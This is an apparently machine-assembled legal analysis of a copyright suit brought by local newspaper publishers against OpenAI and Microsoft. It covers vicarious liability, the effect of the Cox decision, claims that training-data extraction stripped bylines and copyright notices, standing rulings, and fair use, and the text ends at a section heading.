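Microsoft also built and ran a supercomputer solely for OpenAI on Azure, its cloud computing service. The machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors, which put it among the five most powerful publicly known systems in the world. The publishers say Microsoft designed it so that OpenAI could train its models on essentially the entire public internet. In February 2023 Microsoft added Bing Chat, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine, and later renamed it Copilot.

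### Did Microsoft copy the articles itself?

The publishers allege on information and belief that Microsoft was "intimately involved in every step" of training, including building the datasets, but they don't identify any dataset that its staff chose or prepared. The allegation is weakest for WebText. The publishers attribute that dataset to both companies in places, but they also say that OpenAI built it. OpenAI built the dataset for GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019, five months before Microsoft's first investment.

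The New York Times may have better evidence. In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), it said that Microsoft had supplied services whose "principal object" was "to download copyrighted works" and give OpenAI copies. The details are blacked out in the public version. If the Times is right and the services also collected local newspapers' articles, the five publishers would have a much stronger claim that Microsoft itself copied their work.

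It is clearer that training took place on Microsoft's machines. Brown and colleagues wrote in their GPT-3 paper that they trained their models on a computing cluster provided by Microsoft. But owning the machines doesn't necessarily make Microsoft the copier. In the *Cartoon Network* case, the appeals court compared the cable company to a shop owner who charges customers to use a photocopier. Microsoft could make the same comparison, since OpenAI's engineers presumably chose the data and started the training runs. The publishers would then need to show that Microsoft's staff took part in the copying.

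Microsoft also has its own copies of OpenAI's models, or preferential access to them. This helps the publishers' case only if a court accepts that a model is itself an infringing copy of the articles it has memorized.

Microsoft can't as easily blame OpenAI for Copilot's answers, because Microsoft runs the product. In its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the Daily News group says Copilot reproduced the entire text of a Chicago Tribune article one day after the paper published it online, and nearly all of a New York Daily News story about the Yankees' schedule. Stein has described the outputs in the group's original complaint as only portions of articles, but copying a substantial portion can still infringe copyright. The five local publishers have no such example of their own.

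A court may soon rule on this kind of copying in the older cases. PPC Land reported that in September 2026 the news plaintiffs sought summary judgment over retrieval and chatbot answers against Microsoft alone, because a dispute over sanctions was holding up the same request against OpenAI. OpenAI says in its defence that more than 96% of the alleged copying by ChatGPT's browsing feature involved only short extracts from Bing's search index, which Microsoft's crawler builds. The local publishers blame Microsoft for Copilot's answers but don't separately accuse it of infringing by building that index.

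### Could Microsoft control what OpenAI copied?

Vicarious liability requires that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. Count II also depends on OpenAI being liable, so Microsoft is not liable under it if OpenAI's copying was fair use.

The classic New York example is *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963). A department store chain let another company run its record counters, and that company sold bootleg records. The federal appeals court held the chain liable because it could have the record sellers fired and took 10 or 12% of their sales. The court contrasted this with a landlord who charges a fixed rent and doesn't supervise the tenant.

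The publishers say Microsoft "controls and directs" the supercomputing platform, but controlling a platform doesn't necessarily mean controlling what a customer copies on it. Microsoft could have shut down the machine, but it may not have known that OpenAI's data included a Concord Monitor article, and it may have had no way to remove it.

Microsoft's power to shut down the machine could still matter a lot. Few companies could have supplied a comparable system in 2020, so if Microsoft had refused, OpenAI's training might have stopped, at least for a while. Google had much less power over the infringing websites in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007). The federal appeals court for the western states found that Google couldn't stop those sites from posting stolen photographs, because they could keep posting them even if Google ended its advertising deals with them.

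The publishers don't cite any contract term that let Microsoft inspect OpenAI's training data, reject a dataset or suspend a training run. Such a term would be far better evidence of control than the size of the computer.

The newspapers' public evidence against Microsoft is mixed. They quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in 2023 that Microsoft builds the infrastructure while OpenAI is "innovating on the algorithms and the training". That suggests a close partnership in which OpenAI handles the training. They also cite a November 2023 interview in which Nadella discussed Microsoft's work on the joint project. The Center for Investigative Reporting had relied on another remark from that interview, "we have the data", to argue that OpenAI gave Microsoft copies of its articles. Judge Stein called that "a significant inferential leap" in the U.S. District Court for the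 Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025).

The publishers also say in the complaint that OpenAI reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 "at Microsoft's behest". This is some evidence that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, though OpenAI's board had removed Altman without Microsoft's approval. Influence over who runs a company also doesn't imply control over its training data.

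Microsoft's 27% stake doesn't show control either, since the publishers themselves say the OpenAI Foundation controls the business. Even a parent company isn't automatically liable for its subsidiary's infringement. In *Banff v. Limited* (1994), a federal judge in Manhattan required evidence that the parent was involved with the decisions, processes or staff behind the infringement.

The publishers have probably alleged enough to get past a motion to dismiss, since a judge would have to assume at that stage that Microsoft was involved in every step, as they allege. To win, they would need documents or testimony that prove it. The same claim survived Stein's 2025 ruling in the older cases, but that is weak evidence of its strength because Microsoft had not asked him to dismiss it. In September 2026, Microsoft moved for judgment on every remaining claim by the Times and the Daily News group,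 so Stein may now have to decide the question on the evidence.

### Did Microsoft benefit directly?

Microsoft has clearly gained from OpenAI, but vicarious liability requires a *direct* benefit from the infringement. According to the law firm Banner Witcoff, an appeals court reversed the part of a verdict that held Cox Communications, an internet provider, vicariously liable for its customers' music piracy, because Cox had received no "direct financial benefit" from it. Customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music.

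Some of Microsoft's income from OpenAI resembles Cox's fees. If OpenAI paid for computing by the hour, Microsoft earned the same amount whether the machines processed newspaper articles or Shakespeare's plays. A share of OpenAI's profits is closer to the department store's percentage, but it comes from OpenAI's whole business.

Copilot is the best evidence of a direct benefit, because it is a product Microsoft sells that uses OpenAI's models. The publishers rely on Copilot in Count II. The revenue figures they give elsewhere add little, because they cover far more than Copilot. The $75 billion is for all of Azure, and the $82.9 billion is Microsoft's total revenue for one quarter.

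Microsoft could argue that training on the Southeast Missourian isn't why anyone pays for Copilot. The five publishers account for only about one token in 20,000 in C4. The publishers could reply that a language model's value comes from an enormous amount of text, so almost any single owner's share will look trivial. If a small share defeated the claim, a company could avoid vicarious liability by making sure its partner copied from enough owners.

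Retrieval gives the publishers a simpler argument. A person who asks Copilot what happened at last night's council meeting in Cape Girardeau wants the kind of news the Southeast Missourian sells. If Copilot answers by copying the paper's report, the copying is much more clearly linked to the product's appeal. But the publishers allege under Count I that Microsoft itself infringes through Copilot's answers, so this argument helps Count II only where OpenAI did some of the copying.

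### Why is there no claim of contributory infringement?

Besides its claim about ChatGPT's users, the Times accused Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's own infringement. Under the test New York courts then used, either claim required only that the defendant knew, or should have known, of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

Stein allowed the claims about users to proceed in April 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI had argued that their models had substantial lawful uses, relying on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony could sell video recorders even though some buyers used them to infringe copyright. Stein found the comparison unconvincing at that stage because Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale, whereas the AI companies continually answered users' prompts, and because Sony hadn't built its recorder from other people's works.

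The Supreme Court changed the law on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The jury had awarded $1 billion against Cox, and the appeals court had upheld its liability for contributory infringement because Cox kept serving customers that it knew were pirating music. The justices reversed. They held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement." A plaintiff can prove that intent in two ways:

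- the provider induced infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts;
- it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is no longer enough for contributory liability. The Court was unanimous in the outcome, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion that it should have kept the material contribution test, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had taken the same position in its brief. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports that less than two weeks later the Court threw out a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas internet provider and sent the case back for reconsideration.

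The local publishers sued three months after *Cox*, but their complaint doesn't mention the decision. Their lawyers probably left out contributory infringement because of it. The publishers still allege that Microsoft "knew or was willfully blind" to the source of the data and was enabling the training. This looks like a remnant of the test for contributory infringement before March 2026, since a vicarious claim doesn't require knowledge. The allegation may also help the publishers argue that Microsoft infringed deliberately, which could increase damages.

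In *Cox*, the Supreme Court reviewed only the contributory claim. It treats vicarious liability as a separate category, as IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) explains. Count II, the vicarious claim, therefore survives the decision and is now the publishers' only way to hold Microsoft responsible for what OpenAI did.

#### Microsoft's answer

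In August 2026 Microsoft asked the plaintiffs in the older cases to withdraw their contributory claims against it. The Times and the Daily News group did so, but the book authors refused. Microsoft (2026) moved to dismiss the authors' claim on 4 September, the same day it filed its summary judgment papers.

The authors had called the supercomputer "bespoke" and "tailored" to OpenAI's needs. Microsoft replied that it had tailored the system to training language models, and that the authors hadn't alleged that all training infringes copyright. The authors had said that OpenAI could have trained on public-domain books or paid for a licence, and Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI could have done either on the same computer. Microsoft also argued that the authors hadn't alleged that it encouraged OpenAI to infringe, and that investing money and providing technical help, even with knowledge of the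 copying, was what the court in *Cox* had ruled insufficient.

This is a strong answer to a claim that the system was tailored to infringement. Even if Microsoft built the system to process nearly the whole internet, as the local publishers allege, it could also have processed licensed text. Jones Day expects plaintiffs in AI cases to distinguish AI companies from internet providers that passively supply a connection. That distinction might help plaintiffs show that the companies actively encouraged infringement, but it wouldn't change what else the system could do.

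The argument is less effective against Count II. A department store may be liable for bootlegs sold at its record counter if it supervises the counter and takes a share of the sales, even if the counter also sells lawful records. Microsoft would need to show that it lacked control over OpenAI's copying or didn't benefit directly from it. Microsoft's other defence is that training on news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. That defence would defeat both counts if it succeeded. Axios reports that Microsoft also denies that Copilot's answers replace the Times's journalism.

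### OpenAI's parent companies

Count II also covers the OpenAI companies that allegedly directed the others. The publishers describe a chain of ownership with the original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., at the top and several holding companies below it. Further down, OpenAI LP and OpenAI Global developed the models, and OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI, LLC helped sell them. The publishers say that each level is liable for infringement by the companies it controlled. OpenAI LP and OpenAI Global are therefore accused both of infringing and of being responsible for other companies' infringement.

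This claim is mainly a fallback, because Count I already accuses every OpenAI defendant of direct infringement. If a holding company showed that it never copied anything, the publishers could still try to hold it liable for its subsidiaries' copying. Control should be easier to prove here than against Microsoft, since OpenAI, Inc. allegedly owned and controlled all the other OpenAI companies until October 2025.

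The publishers haven't fully updated Count II to reflect the restructuring. It omits the OpenAI Foundation, which they say now controls the business. This may not matter, because they also say the foundation is OpenAI, Inc. under a new name, and Count II names OpenAI, Inc. But they sue the two as separate defendants and would do better to explain how they are related.

### Why Microsoft isn't in Count III

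The publishers bring their claim about removed bylines and notices only against OpenAI. In April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York had dismissed the same claim against Microsoft in three older cases. The plaintiffs in those cases had described Microsoft's cloud computers and its work on Copilot, but Judge Stein found that none of this related to any removal of copyright information by Microsoft.

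He dismissed those claims without prejudice, so they could be filed again with better facts. The local publishers don't appear to have such facts. They describe two programs that extracted text from web pages and allegedly discarded the bylines and notices, but they say OpenAI chose and used both programs. Evidence that Microsoft's engineers helped process the training data could change this. It would matter most to the 30 publishers outside Counts I and II, because it could give them their first claim against Microsoft without requiring them to register any articles.

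## What is the claim about removed bylines and copyright notices?

In Count III, all 35 publishers accuse OpenAI of stripping headlines, bylines, copyright notices and terms of use from their articles when it built its training data. For 30 of them, this is the only claim. The claim will probably survive an early motion to dismiss, especially since a federal appeals court revived a similar lawsuit by Raw Story and AlterNet on 4 December 2026. Winning will be much harder, because the publishers must prove that OpenAI removed the information on purpose and at least had reason to know the removal would help or hide copyright infringement.

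### What section 1202 forbids

Section 1202(b)(1) of the DMCA protects the labels attached to a work, including any number, symbol or link that refers to its byline, copyright notice or terms of use. To win, a publisher has to prove four things, which OpenAI set out in its September 2026 motion against the news plaintiffs:

- the publisher conveyed this information in connection with its article;
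- OpenAI removed or altered it;
- OpenAI did so intentionally;
- OpenAI knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.

The last two concern OpenAI's state of mind. Judge Colleen McMahon in Manhattan called them a "double scienter requirement" in her *Raw Story Order* (2024). Scienter is the legal term for a guilty state of mind. A blogger who pastes a Concord Monitor story onto his own site and deletes the byline so that readers will credit him meets both parts. A library probably meets neither part if its scanner cuts off the bottom inch of every page, including the copyright notice.

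Count III does not require a registered copyright because the registration rule applies to suits over copyright infringement. Removing a byline is a separate wrong, and an owner can sue over it without suing over the copying. The publisher must still own a copyright in the article, and there must be some infringement that the removal could help or hide.

### How an article loses its byline

A newspaper's web page contains menus, advertisements and links as well as the article. In its paper on GPT-2, OpenAI said it extracted the text for WebText from such pages with "a combination of the Dragnet and Newspaper content extractors", two programs that separate the body of an article from the rest of the page.

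Dragnet's creators said in 2013 that they designed it to extract a page's main text and leave out navigation elements, "advertising blocks, copyright notices and the like". The Richner Communications complaint quotes this passage, which is the publishers' best evidence about the software because its designers listed copyright notices among the things to discard.

Newspaper lets users ask for an article's author and title as well as its text, but not for its copyright notice or terms of use. The publishers believe that OpenAI didn't ask for the author or title. They reason that Dragnet generally left this information out and that OpenAI wanted the two programs to produce consistent data.

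They illustrate the claim with a story from Richner's Long Island Herald. If OpenAI processed that page in the way they describe, this is what would have happened to it:

| Part of the page | Does section 1202 protect it? | What the programs would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, "Valley Stream North seniors learn life lessons" | Yes, as the title | Dragnet would have dropped it; Newspaper could have saved it if asked |
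| Byline | Yes, as the author's name | The same |
| Copyright notice | Yes | Dragnet would have dropped it; Newspaper had no option to save it |
| Terms of use | Yes | The same |
| Text of the article | No | Both would have kept it |

What the software removed could vary from page to page. If a site placed the byline in the same block as the opening paragraph, the software might have kept it. It would also have kept a sentence in which a student "told the Herald" something, and a reader could identify the story's source from that. Each publisher will therefore have to show what OpenAI's files contain for its own articles.

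The Herald is also an awkward example. WebText is the only dataset that OpenAI has said it processed with Dragnet and Newspaper, and the publishers' consultant found nothing from Richner, Ogden or 12 other plaintiffs in the public reconstruction of WebText. Those companies need evidence that OpenAI treated pages from Common Crawl in the same way.

### An argument borrowed from The Intercept

The publishers fill that gap with an argument The Intercept made in February 2024. Its lawyers couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they looked at versions that outsiders had recreated. These contained thousands of The Intercept's articles without author names, titles, copyright notices or terms of use, and the lawyers inferred that OpenAI had removed this information from its own copies.

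The local newspapers' lawyers take the same approach as The Intercept's. Both employed a technical consultant, and both explain the lack of a registration requirement in nearly identical sentences. The local publishers' complaint also repeats The Intercept's arguments that ChatGPT would have learned to give authors and titles if its training data had included them, and that users would hesitate to pass on an answer that carried a copyright notice. Its main addition is the discussion of Dragnet and Newspaper, which The Intercept's original complaint didn't mention.

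The publishers have weak evidence that OpenAI removed bylines, copyright notices and similar information from Common Crawl. They say that their articles appear in C4 without the newspaper's name, headline, subtitle, byline, date, copyright notice or links to terms of use, and that "it follows from these examples" that OpenAI removed the information. But Google's researchers made C4 by cleaning Common Crawl data, and one of their rules was to drop every line that didn't end in punctuation. That rule alone would delete the Herald's headline and almost any byline. OpenAI prepared its own copy of Common Crawl separately, so the lines missing from C4 don't show what OpenAI removed.

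The publishers also argue that OpenAI has "never indicated a change" in its extraction method since GPT-2. But elsewhere they complain that OpenAI stopped publishing meaningful details about its data after GPT-2. If so, OpenAI would have said nothing whether or not it had changed its method.

The sample of WebText that OpenAI put online is better evidence than a reconstruction, which may not match the original. Ziff Davis identified complete copies of its articles in the sample, and Stein wrote in his December 2025 ruling that the copies contained no copyright information and no links to any. The local publishers make little use of this evidence, saying only that they believe the same is true of their articles.

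OpenAI has since conceded part of the point. In its September motion, it describes running scripts over web pages to extract text for training, and says that some alleged copyright information "may not be extracted" because it isn't useful for that purpose. So the publishers are probably right that OpenAI's copies of many news articles lack bylines and notices, even though C4 is poor evidence of it. OpenAI's main defences are about why the bylines and notices are missing and whether their removal made any difference.

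### Can a publisher sue if nobody saw the stripped copy?

For two years, judges in the Manhattan court disagreed about whether removing a byline from a private training file harms anyone. The answer matters because federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, even when the defendant broke a statute. This requirement is called standing. Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) explains that in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court required a harm with "a close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognised.

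McMahon found no such harm when she dismissed the suit by Raw Story and AlterNet in November 2024. She read section 1202 as aimed at the spread of works without their copyright information. The two sites had alleged that OpenAI kept stripped copies of their articles, but not that this had any "actual adverse effects" on them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*. She saw no historical parallel for a lawsuit over "mere removal" without dissemination. She also ruled that they couldn't seek an order making OpenAI remove their articles from its data.

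Judge Jed Rakoff reached the opposite result the same month in The Intercept's case, and published his reasons in February 2025. He compared the injury to ordinary copyright infringement, which has long been grounds for a lawsuit even if the copier never shows the copy to anyone. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc v Open AI Inc* (2025) quotes him as saying the injury involved "the same kind of property-based harms". The right to keep a byline attached was fairly new, but he thought it protected the same incentive to create as copyright does. He didn't mention McMahon's decision, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out.

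Rakoff's comparison seems closer to how copyright normally works. A copyright owner can sue over an unauthorised copy without showing lost readers, and Congress treated the removal of copyright information as a related wrong. McMahon's reasoning still has some force, because a reporter loses no readers or credit when a byline disappears from a file on OpenAI's servers.

Stein agreed with Rakoff in April 2025 and again in the Ziff Davis case that December. The five rulings compare as follows:

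| Case | Judge and date | Had the plaintiff shown an injury? | Result for the removal claim against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Story and AlterNet | McMahon, November 2024 | No | Dismissed; appeals court revived it in December 2026 |
| The Intercept | Rakoff, November 2024 | Yes | Allowed to proceed |
| Daily News group and Center for Investigative Reporting | Stein, April 2025 | Yes | Allowed to proceed |
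| New York Times | Stein, April 2025 | Yes | Dismissed because of what the Times had alleged |
| Ziff Davis | Stein, December 2025 | Yes | Allowed to proceed |

#### The Raw Story appeal

Raw Story and AlterNet tried to add detail about how OpenAI had put their articles into its training sets, but McMahon turned them down in April 2025. Their case then moved to Stein with the others, and they asked him to reconsider. In their brief, they called themselves "the outliers", the only plaintiffs in the multidistrict litigation to have lost on standing. Stein disagreed with McMahon on the law but still refused in June 2025. He said it was not extraordinary for two trial judges to disagree and told the sites to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Unable to Use OpenAI Case Merger to Revive IP Claims* (2025).

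The two sites won their appeal on 4 December 2026. The Second Circuit ruled two to one that they had plausibly alleged a real injury, and sent the case back to the trial court (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). The judges didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Libnanews' *Droit d'auteur* (2026) adds that the sites may now rewrite their complaint.

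The Second Circuit's decision matters to the local newspapers because, if the court had agreed with McMahon, OpenAI could have asked Stein to dismiss Count III, leaving 30 of the 35 publishers with no claim. Stein must now follow the decision, although OpenAI can ask the full Second Circuit or the Supreme Court to review it.

The local publishers needed the appeals court's ruling in the Raw Story and AlterNet case. They describe at length how ChatGPT takes readers and advertising from them, but those losses come from the copying and would be the same if OpenAI had kept every byline. About the removal of copyright management information (CMI), they say only that newspapers "rely on CMI information to protect their copyright interests". That is probably enough at this stage, but they will later need evidence of the injury, because the appeals court considered only what Raw Story and AlterNet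 had alleged.

### Did OpenAI remove the information on purpose?

OpenAI says it was just cleaning up text. The raw file behind a web page has thousands of lines of code, and a model trained on that code would mostly produce more of it. OpenAI therefore wrote scripts to keep only the useful block of human language. By its account, the scripts left out everything outside that block, including some copyright information, but didn't look for bylines or notices to delete.

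This explanation makes sense for code, menus and advertisements. It is less convincing for headlines and bylines, which are ordinary English and would be good training material. The publishers can also point out that Newspaper offered authors and titles separately, so OpenAI could easily have kept them. But a programmer who wanted only article text would have had no reason to ask for the rest, whatever he thought about copyright.

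The wording of the statute helps OpenAI. Congress considered a 1995 bill that would have made it unlawful to "knowingly" remove copyright information, but it used "intentionally" in the final law. OpenAI argues that someone can know an action will have a side effect without intending it. The library in the earlier example may know that its scanner cuts off the notices but not intend to remove them.

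OpenAI's best precedent is *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2026. Shutterstock, a website that sells stock photographs, stripped the hidden data, including any copyright information, from every image users uploaded. The court ruled for Shutterstock because unrebutted evidence showed that it did this mainly to avoid computer viruses and the spread of personal information, not "for any reason related to infringement". OpenAI also treated every page alike, and wanting clean text is at least as ordinary a reason as Shutterstock's.

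The publishers could try to distinguish the two cases by arguing that a virus scan is unrelated to a photograph's purpose, whereas OpenAI removed the labels in order to use the articles themselves. Dragnet's designers had also said publicly that it discarded copyright notices. That shows what OpenAI could have known when it chose the program, but the publishers have to prove what it intended. An internal message in which an engineer said that the notices had to be removed would help them much more than any description of the software. If the news plaintiffs have found one, OpenAI doesn't acknowledge it in its motion, where it says there is no evidence of intentional removal.

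### Would the removal help or hide an infringement?

Deliberately removing bylines and copyright notices violates section 1202(b)(1) only if OpenAI had reason to know that doing so would help or hide an infringement. The publishers, who have several infringements in mind, must say which they mean.

#### The copying for training

Removing page clutter helped OpenAI train its models. If the training infringed copyright, the removal arguably facilitated infringement, but if the training was fair use, there was no infringement to facilitate. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted this reasoning in June 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by book authors. He thought Congress would not have excused fair users from liability for copying but still made them liable for removing "some boilerplate" in the process.

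The logic seems sound, and it means that the 30 publishers outside Counts I and II still depend heavily on the outcome of the fair use dispute, even though they aren't suing for infringement.

The publishers also say that OpenAI removed bylines and copyright notices to make the copying harder to detect and prove. Removing them probably didn't make copying harder to detect in the training data itself. Outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's private files anyway, and anyone with access could search by web address, as the publishers' consultant did to break down the C4 results by website.

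#### ChatGPT's answers

The publishers' more promising theory is that a model trained on articles with copyright notices would be more likely to repeat the notices in its answers. Users who saw them might hesitate to copy the text, and newspapers might find out that OpenAI had used their work. On this view, OpenAI gained from removing the notices because ChatGPT's answers looked free to use. This theory could still succeed if training were fair use, because an answer that reprints an article could still infringe.

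OpenAI responds that the news plaintiffs' similar theory is speculation, and that their experts never tested whether a model trained on bylines and notices would attach the right ones to the text it reproduces. The lack of a test is a real gap, because such a model would probably produce copyright notices sometimes but might put the Herald's notice under a story from the Concord Monitor. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same articles, one with the bylines and notices and one without.

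OpenAI also says there is hardly anything to hide. Its expert examined 68 alleged cases of copying that the two sides' experts found across 108 million conversations, and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. For example, a user who pastes in a headline and asks for the story already knows the headline. OpenAI says the news plaintiffs haven't rebutted this finding.

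These figures don't settle the claim, because the statute concerns what OpenAI had reason to know when it removed the information. OpenAI later added filters against copied answers, which may have made such answers rarer than an engineer would have expected in 2019 or 2020. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* doesn't settle the claim either. That case was about whether a company intended its service to be used for infringement, whereas section 1202 requires only reasonable grounds to know that removing the information would help or hide infringement.

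Timing is also a problem for the publishers. When OpenAI built WebText, it had no chatbot and no paying customers who might be misled about the source of an answer. It is easier to argue that OpenAI could foresee such confusion by the time it prepared data for GPT-4, but the publishers know the most about how OpenAI extracted text for GPT-2 and almost nothing about how it did so for GPT-4.

#### The promise to protect customers

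The publishers cite OpenAI's service terms as evidence that it expected infringement. OpenAI promises to cover the costs of business customers who use its models through its programming interface if somebody sues them because ChatGPT's output infringed a copyright. The promise has exceptions, such as for customers who break OpenAI's rules. The publishers argue that a company wouldn't promise this unless it knew that people could infringe copyright while using the product as intended.

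The promise shows that OpenAI saw a risk, but companies often insure customers even against lawsuits the companies expect to win, because business customers want protection from legal bills whatever the outcome. The terms the publishers cite are dated June 2026, more than seven years after OpenAI announced GPT-2, so they are weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew while building WebText. They also provide no evidence on whether removing bylines would make infringement more likely.

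### Which part of the claim is likely to survive?

Southern District of New York (2025) is the best guide to how Stein would treat this claim. In that opinion, he kept the Daily News group's claim and dismissed the Times's. He found that all the plaintiffs had standing, so the outcomes differed because of what they had alleged. He allowed the theory that OpenAI removed the information from its copies while building the training datasets, and he did so again for Ziff Davis. He rejected the Times's theory that ChatGPT removes it when writing an answer. The Times seems to have repaired its claim since, because OpenAI's September motion challenges a concealment theory in the newspaper's third amended complaint.

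The local publishers plead both theories in Count III. Their allegations about the datasets resemble the claims that Stein let proceed, because they name the software, explain what it discards and describe how OpenAI benefited. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must accept reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favour, and the inference that OpenAI used similar methods after GPT-2 is reasonable, though unproven.

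The newspapers' theory about ChatGPT's answers will probably fail. They allege that OpenAI's products "by design" preserve no copyright information, so OpenAI must be removing it. But a model that reproduces an article from memory generates it one token at a time, rather than deleting the byline from a complete page. The theory fits retrieval better, because ChatGPT then starts from a page that may have a byline. However, those answers often link to the source, and links to copyright information count as copyright information under the statute. OpenAI raised this point in the Ziff Davis case, and Stein left it undecided.

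The publishers also left out a related claim that Stein has allowed. Section 1202(b)(3) forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed its copyright information without permission. Ziff Davis brought that claim over the WebText sample, which OpenAI had put online under a licence that let anyone copy and share it. Ziff Davis also relied on OpenAI's terms of use, which purport to transfer ownership of ChatGPT's answers to the user. The local publishers mention the distribution ban when they describe the law, but Count III covers only removal. They could search the sample for their own articles and add the claim, which would give them an injury that even McMahon might have recognised. The defendants might object that the claim came too late. OpenAI raised that objection against Ziff Davis only in its final brief, so Stein refused to consider it.

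The law on intent has become less favourable to the publishers since Stein last ruled on a removal claim, when he decided the Ziff Davis motion in December 2025, before *McGucken*. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a removal claim at the start of *Beaulier v. Meta*, reasoning that keeping the useful parts of something and "discarding the rest" doesn't show intent. OpenAI could ask Stein to dismiss Count III in the same way. The publishers have a good answer, because Stein would not have to follow the San Francisco judge and *McGucken* depended on evidence that they haven't yet had a chance to gather.

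The 30 publishers with no other claim may not still have this one after discovery. Stein will probably decide first whether the news plaintiffs have enough evidence of intent to go to trial. If he rules that they don't, his ruling will concern the same company and much the same software, and the plaintiffs will have had years of access to OpenAI's records. The 30 publishers would then have to find evidence that the Times and the Daily News missed.

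## Is training on news articles fair use?

No court whose rulings bind Judge Stein has decided whether training a language model on other people's writing is fair use. Based on other judges' rulings so far, OpenAI has the better argument about training. Its argument about retrieval, in which ChatGPT fetches a newspaper's page to answer a question, is weaker. Stein now has both questions before him in the older news cases. The 35 local publishers aren't parties to those cases, but his rulings will probably determine how much of their suit is worth pursuing.

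### The four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors when they decide whether copying was fair:

| Factor | What the judge considers | What helps the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the defendant copied the work, and whether it did so for profit | A new purpose, which judges call "transformative" |
| Nature of the work | Whether the work is factual or creative, and whether the owner has published it | A published, factual work |
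| Amount | How much of the work the defendant took | Taking a small part, or no more than the new purpose requires |
| Market effect | What the use does to the market for the work, or to its value | A use that doesn't replace the original |

Judges weigh the factors together, and purpose and market effect usually matter most. The Supreme Court stressed in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that each use needs its own analysis, so Judge Stein could rule that training is fair use but retrieval is not.

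The most important precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), known as the Google Books case, from the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings Stein must follow. Google scanned millions of whole books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets around their search terms. The court found this to be fair use because searching a book differs from reading it, and the snippets revealed too little to replace the book.

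### What the two sides want Stein to decide

OpenAI, Microsoft and the five news plaintiffs all asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. According to PPC Land, the news plaintiffs say in their 92-page brief that the companies copied their archives at five stages. Four are collecting the articles, training on them, using them to ground chatbot answers, and giving users the results. The fifth is redacted in the public version.

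The news plaintiffs claim rights to more than 10.8 million works. The Times accounts for 6,030,928 of them, published between 1928 and 2024. OpenAI responds that it used only 6.3 million of the works in training, according to the plaintiffs' own experts.

The Times and the Daily News group are asking for judgment only on articles that closely match a copy in the companies' data. To test for a match, a computer breaks each article into overlapping three-word sequences. "The council voted to approve" becomes "the council voted", "council voted to" and "voted to approve". At least 80% of an article's sequences must appear in the companies' copy, and the two texts must share 16 words in a row. A jury would consider articles that fail the test. If the local publishers get access to OpenAI's data, they could use the same method to look for their own articles.

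The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI obtained the articles. The news plaintiffs allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine and ran a secret crawler for OpenAI, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026). Bing also covers small newspapers, so the local publishers will want to know whether this is true. OpenAI says it bypassed no paywalls and used a blocklist to filter out the news plaintiffs' websites, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the blocklist included the Times but not The Rye Record, small papers may have had less protection than large ones.

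### Does a chatbot have the same purpose as a newspaper?

OpenAI says that reporters write articles for people to read, whereas it used the articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world so that its models could write new text. In its September motion, OpenAI quotes Judge Alsup, who called such training "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes."

The news plaintiffs argue that the companies copied articles to deliver news to readers, which is what newspapers do. According to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), they quote Microsoft's lead lawyer, who said the advantage of chatbots is that they are "actually designed to answer your question" instead of listing links.

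Both descriptions are partly right. A model that writes computer code and wedding speeches serves purposes that the Concord Monitor doesn't. But a person who asks Copilot what happened at Concord's council meeting wants the reporting that the Monitor sells. The news plaintiffs' description fits retrieval much better than training, and OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of mixing up the two.

The news plaintiffs have another argument that does apply to training. In the *Warhol* case, the Supreme Court held that a copier whose purpose overlaps with the original's may need a particular justification for using that work. According to PayAuthors' summary of their October brief, the plaintiffs say the companies' own experts admit the models didn't need news articles to generalise. If so, OpenAI could have left the news out. OpenAI responds that the copying was justified because it led to a valuable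 service, used by more than a billion people, without giving the public access to the copies.

The experts' admission should apply even more strongly to the local papers, given their tiny share of C4.

OpenAI also points out that the Times uses OpenAI's models, but this probably won't help the fair use defense much. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang earlier refused to make the Times hand over evidence about its use of AI because the companies hadn't shown why it was relevant to fair use, according to SDNY Blog.

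### Facts, and whole articles

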